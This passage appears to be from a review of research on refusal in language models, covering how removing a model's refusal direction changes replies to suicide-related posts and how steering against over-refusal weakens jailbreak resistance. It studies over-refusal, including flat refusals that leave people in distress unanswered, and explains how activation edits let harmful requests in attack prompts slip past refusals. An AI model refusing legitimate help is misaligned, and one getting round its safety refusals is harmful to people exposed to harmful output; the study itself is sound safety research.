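Goel and colleagues then asked whether models refuse these posts through the same internal direction that they use to refuse dangerous requests. Following Arditi and colleagues, they computed the direction as the difference between a model's average activations on generic harmful and harmless instructions, after removing the few instructions that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly in all six open-weight models they examined. Only Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refused enough posts to test whether the direction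 causes refusals. In these two models, removing it almost eliminated explicit refusals of the posts, while removing a random direction changed little. A direction learned without any examples about suicide therefore helps cause these refusals.

The table gives results for the Reddit posts. Each model's set contains every post it originally refused and an equal number it answered, so the refusal rates are higher than they would be on ordinary posts. The last row gives results when the models received a label for each post and written instructions for replying.

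| Percentage of replies | Phi-4-mini, refusals | Phi-4-mini, risk | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 35.3 | 44.7 | 34.0 | 48.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 71.9 |
| Random direction removed | 31.4 | 47.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 |
| Clinicians' instructions | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Without the refusal direction, both models refused less. Across the two models and three sets of posts, the share of replies judged risky rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. Part of the rise may be because a short refusal gives a judge less to object to than a long reply does. But the replies also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm. In Llama, the share that did so on the Reddit posts fell from 73.7% to 52.6%.

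Telling the models what kind of post they were reading had a similar effect. On the full set of Reddit posts, giving Llama a list of the warning signs in each post cut its refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Labeling posts from X as self-harm raised the share of replies from Google's Gemma-3-27B that contained inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included suggesting unsuitable support services and advising escalation when it was not needed.

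The clinicians' instructions worked much better. They distinguish three levels of concern and tell the model how to acknowledge the person's distress, check on their safety and point them to human help. Used without labels, the instructions significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons across the eight models. They also reduced refusals in the models that refused most.

The improvement was largely independent of refusal. When Goel and colleagues restored the lost activity along the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini while it followed the instructions, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky. The instructions had evidently changed what the model wrote as well as whether it answered. Some of the measured gain may come from overlap between the instructions and the scoring questions, which both emphasize noticing signs of danger. Goel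 and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores do not show whether a person in crisis would find the replies helpful.

Tests for toxic language and harmful compliance would miss the failure in these conversations, because a flat refusal contains no toxic wording and gives no dangerous help. Developers have to judge the content of the reply, which requires people who know what a good reply looks like. Refusal is still appropriate when someone asks for self-harm instructions, but Goel and colleagues argue that the model can decline to give them and still respond to the person's distress.

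### Steering against over-refusal

Safety training and weight edits such as DINM can both cause over-refusal. Researchers have tried to undo it by steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations while it runs. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four chat models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to get them to answer harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

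They also tried to protect the refusals that the models should keep. Four of the methods included refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to find the direction. The fifth method finds one direction for needless refusals and another for justified refusals. It takes the overlap out of the needless-refusal direction, then removes what is left of that direction from the model's activity.

Safety was measured twice, once on plain harmful requests and once on 100 harmful requests placed inside each of 25 attack prompts. The scores come from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The table shows one of the methods, which adds the difference between two averages. All scores are out of 100, before and after steering:

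| Model | Alarming but harmless questions answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering made all four models more useful and mostly preserved their refusals of plain harmful requests, but it also made them much easier to attack. Gemma's safety rose by 4 points on plain harmful requests but fell by 16 points under attack prompts. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would think that steering had improved both usefulness and safety.

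Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points, while safety on plain requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. (For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper describes the fall as 35% to 55%, which is relative to the starting score of 55.) The smallest fall came from a method that barely reduced over-refusal in Qwen and badly damaged its general abilities. Protecting justified refusals made little difference, since Goyal and Daumé found falls of 9 to 32 points without it.

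As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0 along its refusal direction. A plain harmful request scores 5, the prop-knife question scores 1, and a harmful request inside an attack prompt scores 0.5, because the attack has already lowered its score. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The plain request now scores 3, so the model still refuses it. The prop-knife question falls to −1 and the model answers it, as intended, but the harmful request inside the attack prompt falls to −1.5, so the model answers that too.

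Goyal and Daumé similarly argue that attack prompts disguise harm so well that steering cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They base this on a plot of the models' internal activity at the last token of each prompt, where harmful requests inside attack prompts lay close to harmless ones. But Zhao and colleagues found that activity at the end of the prompt mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, and that harm is easier to detect at the end of the user's instruction. The plot may therefore show only that the attacks prevented refusal. If harm is still detectable at the earlier token, a steering method could use that signal to determine when to leave refusal unchanged.

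Steering can change how well a model resists attacks even when it isn't meant to change over-refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the targeted behavior. It attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of a model's activity that governs refusal. An edit meant to make a model more polite could also have this side effect, and a toxicity score would not reveal it.

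Developers who want to reduce over-refusal therefore need to test the model on at least three kinds of prompts, which are alarming but harmless questions, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests inside attack prompts. They could also use attack prompts to choose the steering strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the chosen strength may not work against new kinds of attack. Goyal and Daumé chose their own strength by balancing answers to harmless questions against refusals of plain harmful requests, so they did not penalize a loss of resistance to attacks.
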